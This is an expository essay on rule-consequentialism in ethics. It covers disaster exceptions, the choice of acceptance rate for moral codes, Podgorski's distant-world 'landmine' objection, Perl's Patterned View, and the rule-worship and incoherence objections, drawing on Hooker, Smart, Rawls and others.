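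Woollard suggests that the best code contains a duty to contribute regularly to people in continuing need and a separate duty to make large sacrifices when you are personally involved in a crisis, for example because the victim is in front of you and nobody else can help. Most people will rarely face such a crisis, so the total demand stays moderate even though Alice has to get her clothes muddy. The crisis duty should also be fairly easy to teach, since we already find it hard to ignore someone drowning in front of us.

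### The one broad exception

The rule about preventing disasters is the one exception that Brandt and Hooker apply to all the ordinary rules. It would release Ruth from her promise if someone's life were at stake, and it lets you lie to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. This exception does very well on the test above because it takes only a few words to teach, covers emergencies that no one could list in advance, and applies so rarely that people can still rely on one another.

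How bad a disaster must be to justify breaking a rule depends on the rule. Hooker says that it takes much less to justify breaking a promise than seriously injuring someone. Woollard shows the problem with applying a single standard to every rule. If one death never counted as a disaster, you would have to keep a trivial promise while somebody died, but if one death always counted, you could cut off one person's legs to save another person's life. So for Woollard, whether something counts as a disaster depends on the particular rule and context.

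Even with the exception, rule-consequentialism remains distinct from act-consequentialism. If the threshold for breaking a promise is 100 units, the two theories differ on whether to break it for every gain between 0 and 100, including Ruth's.

Any threshold for disaster raises the question of why it is set there. In *Rule consequentialism and disasters* (2013), Kahn imagines a demon who will torture 8 million people in London for a year unless John lies to Harriet. John should obviously lie, and he should still lie if the number is 7,999,999. If we keep subtracting one, Kahn says, we will eventually reach a number too small to count as a disaster. Arneson had asked why, if following the code into a disaster is irrational and wrong, following it into a near disaster is not. Woollard objects to the details, since one person's torture seems enough to justify a lie, but we can restore the puzzle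 by having John cut off Harriet's finger instead of lying to her.

Kahn answers that the line is neither vague nor arbitrary, because the best code itself determines where it falls. Something counts as a disaster if and only if it would be better overall to let everyone break the rule when that is the only way to prevent it.

Woollard agrees that the best code determines what counts as a disaster but doubts that it draws an exact line. Kahn's definition leaves out the difficulty of teaching a code. A code with a precise number for every rule and context would be very hard to learn and even harder to believe in, because nobody could see why saving 412 people justified something that saving 411 did not. People accept an arbitrary speed limit because a clear number helps them avoid dangerous driving and makes penalties fairer, but hardly anyone has to decide whether to cut off a finger to prevent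 mass torture. Woollard expects the best code to leave some cases undecided, and perhaps to call for regret instead of blame whatever the agent chooses. This seems more realistic than an exact line, but it gives John little help.

### Many losses below the threshold

Suppose the threshold for breaking a rule is a loss of 100 units of good, and each of 1,000 people meets one case in which breaking the rule would do 60 units more good than following it. If they all follow the rule, they lose 60,000 units in total, which is 600 times the threshold. The exception still never applies, because each person's loss is below 100 units.

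One reply suggested by Kahn's account is that the threshold is itself chosen by its total results, which already include the 60,000 units. Suppose that lowering the threshold to 50 would let all 1,000 people gain their 60 units. It would also lead each of them to misjudge two ordinary cases, losing 25 units each time, and to lose another 15 units taking precautions against everyone else. The losses would total 65 units per person, or 65,000 in all, so the higher threshold is better by 5,000. If the precautions took only 5 units per person, the lower threshold would be better by 5,000. The best code would then have the lower threshold, and its followers would break the rule in these cases.

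The reply shows that a large total loss doesn't prove the threshold is wrong. It is less persuasive to an agent who can see that her own case is one of the thousand, since the mistakes and precautions that justify the threshold come from other cases. She is in the same position as Iris, the reliable officer. The result also depends on who decides. If the thousand people were branch managers and their head office could break the rule for all of them, 60,000 units would depend on a single decision, and the exception would apply. The difference may be justified, because head office can check the facts carefully once, whereas a thousand managers would each have to judge for themselves.

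Copp (2020), in *The Rule Worship and Idealization Objections Revisited and Resisted*, argues that a satisfactory answer to the charge of rule worship requires a different conception of rule-consequentialism. Copp treats it as a "second-order" theory, which rests on a view about the nature and point of morality and could help us choose between act-consequentialism, deontology and virtue theory instead of competing with them. The good that a code does might then explain why a society should have it, without requiring each person to pursue that good in every act. But the agent with 60 units at stake can still ask whether she should do what the code requires. In the comments on *Objections to Rule Consequentialism*, its author considers it obvious that we should not always do what the best public code directs.

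Kahn's answer also assumes that the best code contains a rule about disasters, but whether it does depends on the facts. In *Pattern-Based Reasons and Disaster*, Dietz (2023) borrows a case from Podgorski in which the best code has no such rule. A machine will produce wonderful results if everyone accepts the rule "Do a jumping jack at noon, no matter what", but not if they accept the same rule with an exception for disasters, so the best code leaves the exception out. Some people have not actually accepted the code, and as a result a jumping jack at noon would cause a disaster, yet rule-consequentialism still seems to require one.

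Dietz prefers a principle that does not depend on any code. He holds that we have reasons to play our part in good patterns of behaviour, such as keeping promises, and reasons that come from the effects of our own acts. Once those effects are important enough, they override any reason to play our part, however valuable the pattern, just as a six of hearts or higher might beat any club in a card game. No strange machine can remove this principle, but Dietz admits that it looks ad hoc and its threshold seems arbitrary, whereas a rule-consequentialist can explain both the exception and the threshold by their results. For anyone choosing rules for actual people, that explanation is probably worth more than protection against the machine. Neither approach will necessarily recover the 60,000 units, because Dietz's principle also lets people put the pattern first when the stakes are below its threshold.

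## Allowing for people who do not accept the rules

Moral teaching always fails with some people, and a code that would be excellent if everyone accepted it can be disastrous when many do not. The standard example is pacifism, which works if everyone is a pacifist but fails when some people are murderers. Derek Parfit called this the *ideal-world objection*, and Rumbold describes the flaw it alleges in rule-consequentialism as potentially fatal.

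Judging codes by acceptance instead of compliance does not solve this problem. Podgorski points out that violence would be very rare if everyone accepted pacifism, and that pacifism is simpler than a code with rules about when to fight back. The difficulty of teaching complex codes, which kept the best code from turning into act-consequentialism, therefore favours pacifism. Most rule-consequentialists have instead changed the acceptance rate at which they compare codes.

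### Choosing an acceptance rate

Suppose a community has to choose between pacifism and a code of limited self-defence, which lets people use as much violence as they need to stop an attack. These invented scores show how much good each code does at three acceptance rates.

| Code | 100% accept it | 90% accept it | 50% accept it | Average | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacifism | 100 | 20 | −40 | 27 | 100 |
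| Limited self-defence | 95 | 80 | 40 | 72 | 95 |

The simplest proposal is to assume that everyone accepts the code. Pacifism then does 5 units more good than self-defence, although it would do 80 units less if only half the community accepted it. Choosing a rate of 100 per cent avoids having to justify a lower one, and Teemu Toppinen defended it in 2016. But Tobia, in *Rule-Consequentialism’s Assumptions*, objects that it can favour codes that do well only in a situation that will probably never arise.

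*A Counterexample to Parfit's Rule Consequentialism* (Nebel 2012) raises a different problem for a formula of Parfit's that also assumes universal acceptance. Nebel imagines an Indifference World, where people have moral beliefs but never act on them. They would behave the same way whichever code they accepted, so all codes would have equally good results. If no code is therefore best, the formula forbids nothing, not even murder, but if every code is best, people must follow rules that contradict one another.

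Hooker can avoid this because, on his definition, people accept a rule only if it affects their motives. Parfit can't easily say the same, since he treats believing a principle as enough for accepting it, and thinks we can believe that an act is our duty without having any inclination to do it. One of Parfit's replies was that we should look for the principles whose acceptance would be best across all possible worlds, so that Indifference World would make no difference. Nebel answers that the possible worlds include an Evil World, where people do whatever they believe is wrong. A rule against torture would lead to more torture there, but that is no reason to give up the rule here.

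Hooker assumes an acceptance rate of 90 per cent, at which self-defence wins by 80 to 20. Critics call this figure arbitrary, but the exact figure hardly matters in our example because, if the scores change steadily between 90 and 100 per cent, self-defence wins at any rate in that range below about 99.2 per cent. It would matter if the ranking of two codes reversed at 88 per cent, because Hooker would then have to explain why a difference of two percentage points in the assumed rate should determine what is right.

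Assuming 90 per cent acceptance may also be too optimistic. *Solving the ideal worlds problem* contrasts this figure with John Rawls's view that reasonable people in a free society will normally disagree about fundamental questions in ways that cannot be reconciled. A society is much easier to keep stable when nine in ten people share a morality, so a test that assumes this may not identify the rules of toleration that a more divided society needs.

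Michael Ridge thinks a theory is utopian if it offers no guidance about people who reject the code, and he thinks the choice of any single acceptance rate below 100 per cent is arbitrary. He therefore averages a code's expected value over all acceptance rates, and on the three rates in our table self-defence wins by 72 to 27. Hooker and Fletcher reply that an anomaly can distort the average. Suppose we test two codes at ten rates, from 10 to 100 per cent. A steady code scores 80 at every rate, while an erratic one scores 300 at 10 per cent and 70 at all the others. The erratic code wins by 93 to 80, although it does worse at every rate except 10 per cent, which nobody expects. Using the median instead of the mean would reverse the result, but as Tobia notes, Ridge would then need a reason for preferring one kind of average to another.

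Hooker and Fletcher are particularly interested in how the two methods differ over doing good for others. If few people accept a duty to help, each person who does accept it faces more unmet need, so a demanding rule may do a great deal of good per helper. Unlike Hooker's test, Ridge's average includes these low rates of acceptance, so Ridge's version may well require larger sacrifices.

Holly Smith proposed, but did not finally endorse, judging each code at the acceptance rate where it does best. Getting everyone to accept a code may have drawbacks, so Smith expects most codes to do best when some people still reject them. Podgorski expects this to be enough to rule out pacifism, but in our example it isn't, because pacifism's best score is 100 and self-defence's is 95. The result would change if winning over the last tenth of the community lowered a code's score by more than 20 units. Pacifism's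 best score would then be below 80, and self-defence can score 80 without winning over that last tenth. Tobia objects that the method ignores how likely a code is to achieve its best rate, so it could recommend a very risky code.

Parfit also suggested that we follow the code that does best at every acceptance rate. Our example has no such code, since pacifism does best at 100 per cent and self-defence does best at the other two rates. Podgorski sees no reason to expect one in real life either. *Climb every mountain?* (Ridge 2009) presents averaging as a way to keep Parfit's insight that all acceptance rates matter while avoiding a fatal objection to Parfit's version.

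Tobia himself proposes weighting each acceptance rate by its probability. If the only possible rates are 90 and 100 per cent, the community should choose pacifism only if it is more than about 92 per cent sure that everyone would accept whichever code it chose. This seems the best of the proposals for someone who has to choose rules, because it treats acceptance like any other uncertain fact. It also gives little weight to anomalies at unlikely rates. But someone has to estimate the probabilities, which may differ between codes because people may be more willing to accept a right to defend themselves than a duty not to.

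### What else the scores assume

An acceptance rate does not specify who accepts the code. Podgorski's example is a rule that requires the wealthiest 10 per cent to give half their income to charity. Suppose the ten wealthiest people in a town of 100 earn £200,000 each, and 90 per cent of the town accepts the rule. The rule raises £1 million if the ten people who reject it are the poorest, but nothing if they are the wealthiest.

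We also need to know what people who reject a code will do instead. Pacifism might deserve its score of 20 when 90 per cent of people accept it if the other tenth includes some violent criminals. If the other tenth are all peaceful people who would fight only to protect their neighbours, pacifism might do almost as well as it does at 100 per cent. Tobia adds that a close-knit group of dissenters may have very different effects from the same number of dissenters spread across the population.

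Timothy Miller hoped to calculate the acceptance rate instead of choosing one. He argues that we should assess a code together with a particular method of teaching and enforcing it, and work out how many people would accept the code as a result. Tobia replies that no method guarantees a particular rate, so we still have to choose between the best case, the average and the other options. We also cannot be sure that schools and courts will carry out a method as we intended. In Tobia's example, an attempt to introduce method 1 may lead to any of four methods, and the value of each code depends on which one results.

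| Method that results | Probability | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 | Code 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 60% | 1 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Method 2 | 20% | 5 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Method 3 | 10% | 5 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Method 4 | 10% | 9 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Four reasonable ways of dealing with the same uncertainty lead to four different codes. Code 1 has the highest simple average, 5, Code 2 has the highest single score, 10, and Code 3 has the highest expected value, 6.4. Code 4 is the safest choice because it never scores below 4.

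Tobia concludes that the acceptance rate is only one of many assumptions rule-consequentialists must make. Another is how closely the future will resemble the present, since a code that does well today may do badly in different circumstances. Tobia thinks weighting by probability is plausible for all of these uncertainties, though we could treat some differently from others. Tobia argues that having to make such choices does not make the theory hopelessly arbitrary, because every plausible moral theory involves similar choices and we can argue for one option over another. This defence is fair, but it means that two rule-consequentialists could agree about all the facts and still disagree about which acts are wrong.

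### Podgorski's landmines

Changing the acceptance rate does not answer Podgorski's complaint that these theories depend on worlds beyond the agent's control. If the actual rate is 60 per cent, she can no more bring about a world with a rate of 90 per cent than one of universal pacifism. Podgorski therefore calls the more general problem the *distant-world objection*.

Podgorski illustrates the point with *utility landmines*, hypothetical devices that do nothing until some precise condition holds. When it does, a *goodmine* releases an enormous amount of good, and a *badmine* destroys the universe. The jumping-jack machine in Dietz's argument works like a goodmine. A *dud* is a mine so remote that nothing you do could set it off or leave others with the burden of setting it off or avoiding it.

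Podgorski proposes three constraints on any plausible moral theory:

1. You must not set off a badmine if you can avoid it without doing something even worse.
2. You must not fail to set off a goodmine if you could do so without a comparable moral cost.
3. What you ought to do does not, in general, depend on which duds exist.

The mines exaggerate features of more ordinary cases. Pacifism is like a goodmine that goes off only if everyone is a pacifist. The rule "if you play an instrument, play the oboe" is like a badmine that goes off when too many people follow it.

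Suppose that a goodmine will go off if 90 per cent of people accept a rule requiring a jumping jack at noon, no matter what. Only 60 per cent actually accept it, and at that rate any jumping jack at noon will set off a badmine. Hooker's test selects the rule because of the goodmine, and so requires people to set off the badmine, which violates the first constraint. If we replace the badmine with a second goodmine that goes off only if nobody does a jumping jack today, the rule still requires people to do jumping jacks, which violates the second. No individual can set off the original goodmine, because no individual can raise the rate from 60 to 90 per cent, but it still determines what everyone must do, which violates the third. As in Dietz's example, the best code would contain no rule about preventing disasters.

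Ridge's average has the same problem. Suppose the rule produces 10,000 units of good at each of the 90 and 100 per cent rates, loses 5,000 at the actual rate of 60 per cent, and makes no difference at the other seven rates. Its average over the ten rates is 1,500, which will be higher than any ordinary code's, so people must follow it and lose the 5,000. The rule would also be selected if we judged each code at its best rate. Parfit's test might select nothing, because mines that reward different rules at different rates can ensure that no code is best at all of them.

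Tobia's weighting works in this example if everyone knows that the rate is 60 per cent. But it still compares codes by what would happen if people accepted each one, so a dud attached to a rival code could change the result.

Podgorski considers whether a theory that judges codes by their results at several rates of compliance could solve the problem by including the agent's actual situation. Suppose Ruth is beside a badmine that will go off only if she does a jumping jack in exactly her present circumstances. If we leave out the effects of her jumping jack, a rule that requires it may win because of its results elsewhere, and she would be required to cause a catastrophe. If we include them, the collapse argument works after all and the theory turns into act-consequentialism, because adding "except in exactly these circumstances, in which do whatever would be best" improves any code that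 requires her to do less than the best act.

Theories that judge codes by acceptance are better protected against the collapse, because people have to learn each exception and a mine may reward only those who accept the rule without exceptions. But these theories can favor a code that would be catastrophic at the acceptance rate Ruth actually faces, if it does enough good at other rates.

The third constraint, that facts about distant worlds never matter, would rule out the duds, but it would also rule out the usual rule-consequentialist case against framing an innocent person. That case depends on what would happen if every sheriff framed innocent people, which no individual sheriff can bring about. Podgorski's objection therefore threatens the feature that makes rule-consequentialism attractive.

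### Ignoring the mines or outweighing them

One reply, similar to one that Gideon Rosen credits to Parfit, is to assess codes only in *normal* worlds, which contain no such devices. Podgorski finds this idea of normality obscure and the restriction ad hoc. We count the effects of other machines when we assess a code, and if we discovered one of these devices tomorrow, it would be dangerous to ignore it. The reply works better for someone choosing rules than for someone defining rightness. Nobody has evidence of a goodmine that rewards jumping jacks, so the possibility hardly affects a code's expected value. But cases like pacifism have similar effects without any such device, so we can't set them aside as abnormal.

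Another reply is that the best code gives us only one kind of reason among others. Woodard (2007) argues in *A New Argument Against Rule Consequentialism* that plausible versions of the theory recognise the same two kinds of reason as Dietz, which Woodard calls *pattern-based* and *act-based*. Ruth's act-based reason not to destroy the universe would then outweigh her pattern-based reason to do a jumping jack. Podgorski answers that a dud could still determine what she should do when her other reasons were evenly matched. It would also be difficult to make pattern-based reasons strong enough to matter without sometimes permitting people to do terrible things because of them.

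Podgorski does accept reasons that come from patterns people are actually carrying out. A getaway driver has a reason to refuse to take part in a robbery, even if it would go ahead without her. It is less clear that we have reasons to play our part in patterns that will never exist. In an example from David Estlund, two doctors, Slice and Patch, are both needed for an operation, but each plays golf because he knows that the other won't turn up. Podgorski is not convinced that Slice acts wrongly, since turning up alone would be futile at best and might harm the patient. If Patch doesn't act wrongly either, the patient goes without the operation though nobody has done anything wrong.

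### Perl's version without hypothetical comparisons

*Solving the ideal worlds problem* tries to preserve the sheriff's reason for holding a fair trial without comparing distant worlds. Perl's theory, the *Patterned View*, requires the best rules to be sufficiently general, so a rule that lets only me frame people is not eligible. It also requires us to credit each rule with all the good and bad that actually results from the acts it classifies as right.

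Suppose that 99 sheriffs hold fair trials, which sustain a public trust worth 5,000 units, while a hundredth secretly frames someone and gains 400 units by saving a net four lives. A rule that always requires fair trials gets credit for the 5,000 units. A rule that requires framing people when discovery is unlikely gets credit for only the 400, because the fair trials that sustain trust count as wrong under that rule. The fair-trials rule is therefore better, and the hundredth sheriff acted wrongly. This comparison relies on what the sheriffs actually did, so it doesn't require imagining what would happen if every sheriff framed people.

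Duds make no difference to Perl's theory, because they are never triggered. The theory also doesn't need an acceptance rate, which helps with a problem Smith raised about conditional rules, such as "keep your waste out of the river if enough other factories do". People who accept such a rule may all keep their waste out or all discharge it, depending on what they expect of one another, so the acceptance rate doesn't determine how much good the rule does. Perl can assess the rule by what people actually do.

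The theory is less useful where good patterns do not exist. In a war of all against all, nobody holds fair trials, so there is no trust to credit to a rule that requires them. Perl accepts that people in such a world would have roughly the same obligations as under act-consequentialism. A less extreme example is a country that has always filled jobs through patronage and always will. A merit-based system might do much more good, but it gets no credit because it never exists. Perl suggests that the best code will also require people to choose a greater benefit over a lesser one when no other rule forbids it, so employers should still appoint the better candidate. That is the right result, but it depends on judging appointments one at a time, and some benefits of a merit-based system may appear only when most employers adopt it.

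Rumbold argues that Perl's theory does not escape the objection, because actual events can be just as far beyond an agent's control as hypothetical ones. Rumbold imagines a game show in which two contestants each press a green or a red button to win money for a life-saving charity. Suppose they save 100 people if both press green, 50 if both press red, and nobody if they press different buttons. Twenty previous pairs all pressed green, but your partner truthfully tells you she will press red. You should press red as well and save 50 people. But the Patterned View seems to require you to press green and save nobody, because the 2,000 lives already saved count in favour of a rule telling contestants to press green.

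Perl could propose a better rule: press green unless your partner is pressing red. It would get credit for the same 2,000 lives and require you to press red. Rumbold then supposes that someone will invent a badmine years from now, and that a contestant will set it off by following this conditional rule. Perl's theory counts future harm as well as past good, so the badmine makes the simpler rule better after all, and you must press green today.

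Rumbold gives another example that doesn't involve a machine. You and a colleague are judges who have to sentence a large group of criminals. If you both judge properly, the sentences will be just, and if you both decide at random, they will be moderately unjust. If you disagree, the cases will go to an appeal court that is notorious for extremely unjust sentences. Your colleague refuses to judge properly. A rule requiring fair trials, which is Perl's main example of a good rule, would still have you judge properly, which would lead to the worst of the three outcomes. Perl could accept this implication, but Hooker and Parfit could also accept the awkward implications of their own theories, so Perl's theory would have no advantage over theirs.

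Counting only what actually happens also creates a new difficulty. Most of the harm from an extramarital affair may come from its discovery. The pleasure from affairs that stay secret would then count in favor of a rule permitting them, without that harm counting against it. Perl could reply that nobody knows in advance which affairs will stay secret, so a usable rule would have to permit all those that seem safe, and some of these will be discovered. This makes the rule look worse, but whether such affairs are wrong would still depend on how often people happen to get caught.

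### Whether the objection begs the question

Perl also argues that some versions of the objection beg the question. Rosen's version involves gremlins instead of landmines, and Perl distinguishes inactive gremlins, which never do anything, from active ones. An inactive gremlin might threaten to cause havoc if everyone agreed on a moral code, which they never will. Perl agrees that its presence can't affect what is right. Otherwise two people could do the same things with the same intentions and results, but one would act rightly and the other wrongly. This counts against any theory that lets merely possible patterns determine what is right, including those of Hooker, Ridge and Parfit.

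An *active* gremlin is one that actually causes disasters, for example one for each person who rejects the morality of Roman slave-owners. Theories based on actual patterns seem to imply that this gremlin could make it permissible to beat slaves, which most of us find absurd. As in other gremlin cases, Perl denies that our reaction is evidence against these theories. It would be good evidence only if we could tell how moral truths would change if the consequences of rules changed, and rule-consequentialists must already deny that we can.

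This might answer Rumbold's future badmine, which, like a gremlin, is remote from ordinary life, but it is much less convincing as an answer to the game show or the two judges. People often have to decide what to do when somebody else won't co-operate, so if communities have learned about morality from experience, as Mill thought, they have probably learned about such cases. Perl accepts that rule-consequentialism may still prove indefensible.

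Podgorski allows a more limited use of distant worlds. We can compare them to decide which institutions or practices a society should have, as Rawls did, provided that we don't infer that each person may simply act as the best practice requires. People who choose rules for others may have options that individuals lack. A government that controls the schools, for example, may be able to raise the acceptance rate of a code from 60 to 90 per cent, so a world with a rate of 90 per cent is a real option for it. A citizen acting while the rate is still 60 per cent cannot choose that world, even if the government was right to aim for it.

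## Deciding whether to follow a rule that makes things worse

Suppose Ruth's community has found the best code and she has accepted it. On Friday night she still sees that breaking her promise to Paul would do two units more good than keeping it, even after allowing for his feelings, the effect on trust and her own bias. Losing two units is far from a disaster, so the code requires her to keep her promise and clear the garage. But if she accepted the code only because of the good it does, it is hard to see what reason she has to follow it this time.

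### Rule worship

Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, argued that an agent has no reason to follow a rule when she knows that breaking it would have better results. If following a rule gives the best results in 99 per cent of cases, anyone who lacks the time or impartiality to work out the consequences has very good reason to follow it. But suppose an agent has worked them out, trusts her own impartiality and knows that this is one of the other cases. Smart held that if she still follows the rule, and lets some avoidable misery happen, she is treating it as an idol, which he called "superstitious rule-worship".

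Mill compared moral rules to the nautical almanack, which saves sailors from doing astronomical calculations at sea. Smart thought the comparison misleading, because a real almanack always agrees with the calculations behind it. He imagined slightly irregular heavens, in which the almanack gives a ship's correct position 99 per cent of the time and a long calculation always gives it. Sailors in a hurry would still use the almanack. But a navigator who had done the calculation and was sure of it would be foolish to steer by the almanack instead.

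Smart adds that the navigator should stick to the almanack if she is likely enough to have made a slip. Suppose the almanack is wrong once in 100 times and the navigator once in 1,000, and that their errors are independent. If they disagree and one of them is right, there is a 91 per cent chance that the navigator is right. If she is wrong once in 20 times, the chance is only 16 per cent. Smart's charge therefore applies to Iris, who was usually right, but not to Dana, the police officer who was wrong about most of the exceptions she thought she had found.

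In Smart's moral example, he promises a friend dying on a desert island that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After being rescued, Smart realises that a hospital could do more good with the money. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it would not weaken anyone's trust. It would slightly weaken Smart's own habit of keeping promises, and he would have to lie whenever someone asked what his friend had wanted. Smart is pretty sure he would keep the promise in practice, and he thinks other people would be right to condemn him if they discovered he had broken it. But he concludes that it would be most rational to give the money to the hospital.

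The best code probably wouldn't release him from the promise just because the hospital would save lives, though a rule-consequentialist might argue that the rule about preventing disasters does so. Almost any large sum could save a life somewhere, so an exception that broad would release people from most of their debts. If the exception is narrower, the jockey club gets the money.

Smart could understand "this act would do the most good" as a reason for acting, but not "acts of this kind usually do the most good". He compared the second reason to choosing the whole Australian cricket team from the Harvey family because the Harveys would make a better team than any other family. But selectors can pick players one at a time, whereas a community needs general rules because it can't teach a separate rule for every act. If the selectors could choose only whole families, they would be right to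 choose the Harveys. Ruth, however, isn't choosing for a community and can pick out this one act, so she is on the other side of Alexander's gap from the people who chose the code.

### The incoherence objection

The obvious way to answer Smart is to explain how much good the code does, but this invites a second objection. Rajczi, in *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism*, gives a careful version of it, which concerns our moral reasons. It runs roughly as follows:

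1. The objective is the only thing that is good in itself.
2. We have most moral reason to do whatever produces most of what is good in itself.
3. In a divergence case, breaking the best code produces more of the objective than following it.
4. So in a divergence case we have most moral reason to break the code.
5. Rule-consequentialism says that breaking the code is wrong.
6. If an act is wrong, we have most moral reason not to do it.
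7. So rule-consequentialism implies that we have most moral reason not to do what we have most moral reason to do.

Rajczi limits the argument to moral reasons because a theory isn't incoherent merely for requiring people to act against their interests or desires. For example, some act-consequentialists think our reasons depend on our desires, and so admit that a person may lack sufficient reason to do what is right, but nobody calls their theory incoherent for that. Ruth's difficulty is different because her reason to go to the food bank is a moral one.

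The objections of rule worship and incoherence together form a dilemma. If Ruth says that she should keep her promise because the rule requires it, Smart will call her a rule worshipper. If she explains what the rule is for, she appeals to the total good, which here favours the food bank. She needs another reason to keep her promise, one consistent with her reason for choosing the code.

### Acts that exist only within a practice

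A year before Smart's paper, Rawls's *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955) argued that people sometimes have no right to reconsider whether to follow a rule. Rawls distinguished two views of rules. On the *summary* view, a rule records how similar cases have turned out. Someone might decide several times that it was best not to tell a dying patient the truth, and then make this a rule. Ill people could ask questions and get false answers whether or not anyone had such a rule. On this view, anyone may set the rule aside if it seems wrong for a particular case.

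On the *practice* view, the rules come first. A practice is an activity whose rules define its roles, moves, penalties and so on. People could throw a ball or run across a field without the game of baseball, but they couldn't steal a base. If a batter asked for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole, the other players would assume he was joking. He could still argue after the game that allowing four strikes would improve baseball.

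Rawls thinks promising is a practice in which people give up the freedom to decide later by weighing the results, so that others can make plans. If someone explains a broken promise only by saying that breaking it was best on the whole, we may wonder whether he knows what "I promise" means. The practice allows other defences, such as that keeping the promise would have had extremely severe consequences. We can justify the practice by the good it does without letting people use the same argument about each promise they make.

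Rawls makes a similar point about punishing the innocent. When a critic says that utilitarians would hang an innocent man to deter others, Rawls asks who would have the authority to do so. He imagines an institution called "telishment", under which senior officials may secretly convict innocent people during a crime wave. Nobody could easily check the officials, and the public would never know whether a convict had been punished or telished. Such an institution is very unlikely to do more good than harm. This is a good argument against giving officials the power, but it doesn't deal with a sheriff who frames somebody without any authority and keeps it secret.

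The argument also covers only some rules. It applies to promises, wills and legal punishment, and to theft and trespass, which presuppose the institution of property. But people could kill, injure or abandon one another without any practice to define these acts, so the argument doesn't explain why killing the young man in Transplant is wrong. Rawls himself says that practices define "relatively few actions of the moral life".

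The rule that drivers in Britain keep to the left might look like part of a practice. Smart argues that it gives us a reason to drive on the left only because it indicates what other drivers will probably do. If the same rule existed in a country of anarchists who always did the opposite of what they were told, we should drive on the right. Rawls need not disagree, since anyone can drive on the left without a rule.

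Even with promises, the reply seems to prove less than Ruth needs. The batter can't have a fourth strike, but a promisor can break his promise. He can admit that the practice gives him no defence and still ask whether he should break it. Rawls considers a son who has secretly promised his dying father to handle the estate in a certain way. As a promisor, the son isn't allowed to weigh the results. If he considers the practice as a reformer would, he will find good reasons not to allow an exception for secret promises, because people often want to give and receive them. But if he breaks his promise and nobody finds out, the practice won't change.

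Smart could accept most of this, since he already agrees that others may condemn him for giving the money to the hospital. Rawls adds an explanation of why "it was best on the whole" is not an acceptable excuse. Someone who accepts rules only for the sake of the objective can use this to explain why she joined a practice that denies her the excuse. But to remain bound on Friday night, she has to treat the promise itself as a reason, whatever keeping it achieves.

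### Hooker's denial that we must maximise the good

Hooker thinks critics who call rule-consequentialism incoherent wrongly assume that its proponents must be committed to always maximising the good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that the theory consists of only two claims: that we should select rules by their consequences, and that the selected rules determine which acts are wrong. There is therefore no contradiction in forbidding an act that would maximise the good.

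A person who follows the theory need not have that commitment either. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* describes Sue, whose ultimate aim is to act in ways she can defend impartially. She thinks that following impartially justified rules achieves this, and that rule-consequentialism gives the best account of which rules those are. In Ruth's place, Sue could keep the promise without acting against that aim.

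This defence depends on why we accept the theory. We could start from the idea that the goal of morality is to produce the best consequences, and argue that people would produce them by accepting rule-consequentialism. Hooker thinks they probably would, but rejects the argument for two reasons. Its starting point needs a defence that the argument can't supply, and the theory that would be most useful for people to believe might not be true. The encyclopedia entry also concedes that anyone who argues this way comes very close to being committed to maximising the good, which makes the charge of incoherence harder to avoid. Hooker argues instead that the theory fits and explains our moral convictions better than its rivals.

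Card (2007) objects in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism* that this only replaces one problem with another. If Hooker's theory isn't inconsistent, it is "desperately unmotivated as a form of consequentialism", because it relies on some ultimate value other than good consequences. Card adds that fitting our convictions gives an act no consequentialist value. Keeping Ruth's promise is worth 10 units whether or not we all feel that she should keep it. Card also suspects that Hooker treats agreement with our convictions as valuable in itself, because Hooker uses those convictions to choose between codes with equal expected value.

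Hooker (2007), in *Rule-consequentialism and Internal Consistency*, replies that systematising our convictions and finding an impartial justification for them are standards for judging moral theories, not extra goods that compete with well-being. An astronomer may prefer the theory that best fits her observations without supposing that the planets move in order to fit them. Hooker adds that a rule-consequentialist can have a standing commitment to do good for others without an overarching commitment to maximise the good, which would include the agent's own good.

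The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also gives a practical reason for choosing the code closer to conventional morality when two codes look equally good. Social changes often have unexpected effects, and these usually seem to be bad. This reason doesn't require us to treat agreement with our convictions as a further good.

Hooker seems to be right that the theory is consistent. But Card had anticipated the point about method and says it supports his case. If a theory's fit with our convictions is only a way of testing the theory, it adds nothing to the value of the act, so we still don't know why Ruth should do what the theory says.

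### Whether the best code gives us reasons

Rajczi also accepts that Hooker has answered the usual charge of incoherence, but thinks the version about moral reasons remains unanswered. Rule-consequentialism ranks codes by the total good they do, which suggests that the good matters and that more of it is better. So it is natural to think that we have more reason to do an act that produces more good. The theory doesn't strictly imply this, but its defenders need to explain why it is false.

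Rule-consequentialists could try Hooker's method of reflective equilibrium again. Most of us are confident that we have decisive moral reasons not to lie or steal, so perhaps the best account of our reasons will include these. Rajczi replies that reflective equilibrium must also take account of general claims we find plausible, such as the claim that we have reason to produce more good. We can't assume that our judgements about lying and stealing would outweigh this claim.

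Changing the objective doesn't seem to help. If the best code promotes both equality and well-being, Ruth will have more reason to do whatever produces the better combination of the two, and this will sometimes mean breaking the code. We might instead say that people are valuable, and that we should respect them by not hurting or deceiving them. The best code may well also forbid hurting and deceiving people, but Rajczi argues that this would be a coincidence. People's value might explain why Ruth shouldn't let Paul down, but it doesn't explain why she should follow whichever rules would do the most good if people accepted them.

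The remaining option is to say that an act's conformity with the best code is itself a decisive reason to do it, and that nothing further explains why. Rajczi considers this coherent, but it doesn't explain why Ruth should follow rules that would do the most good if everyone accepted them, even though not everyone does, or why the rules should promote well-being and not something else. Explanations must end somewhere in every theory, but they end sooner in this one than in theories that can appeal to the value of well-being or of persons. Rajczi therefore treats the problem as a serious disadvantage to be weighed against those of other theories, not as a refutation.

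Woodard is more optimistic in *Reasons for Rule Consequentialists*. He argues that Hooker's kind of theory can account for our reasons if we recognise that only some of the rules in the best code specify reasons, while others have different functions. Ruth's reason might then be that she gave Paul her word, and the code would explain why giving one's word counts as a reason. This sounds much closer to how people ordinarily think about promises, and the charge of rule worship seems much less apt. Smart could still ask why the code should decide what counts as a reason when going to the food bank would do more good.

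None of this helps someone who, unlike Sue, accepts rules only for the sake of the objective. To use Hooker's reply, she would have to stop treating the greatest good as her ultimate aim and care more fundamentally about acting in a way she can defend impartially. Even that wouldn't commit her to rule-consequentialism, since act-consequentialists also count everyone's good equally. She would also have to be convinced that Hooker's theory gives the best account of impartial rules.

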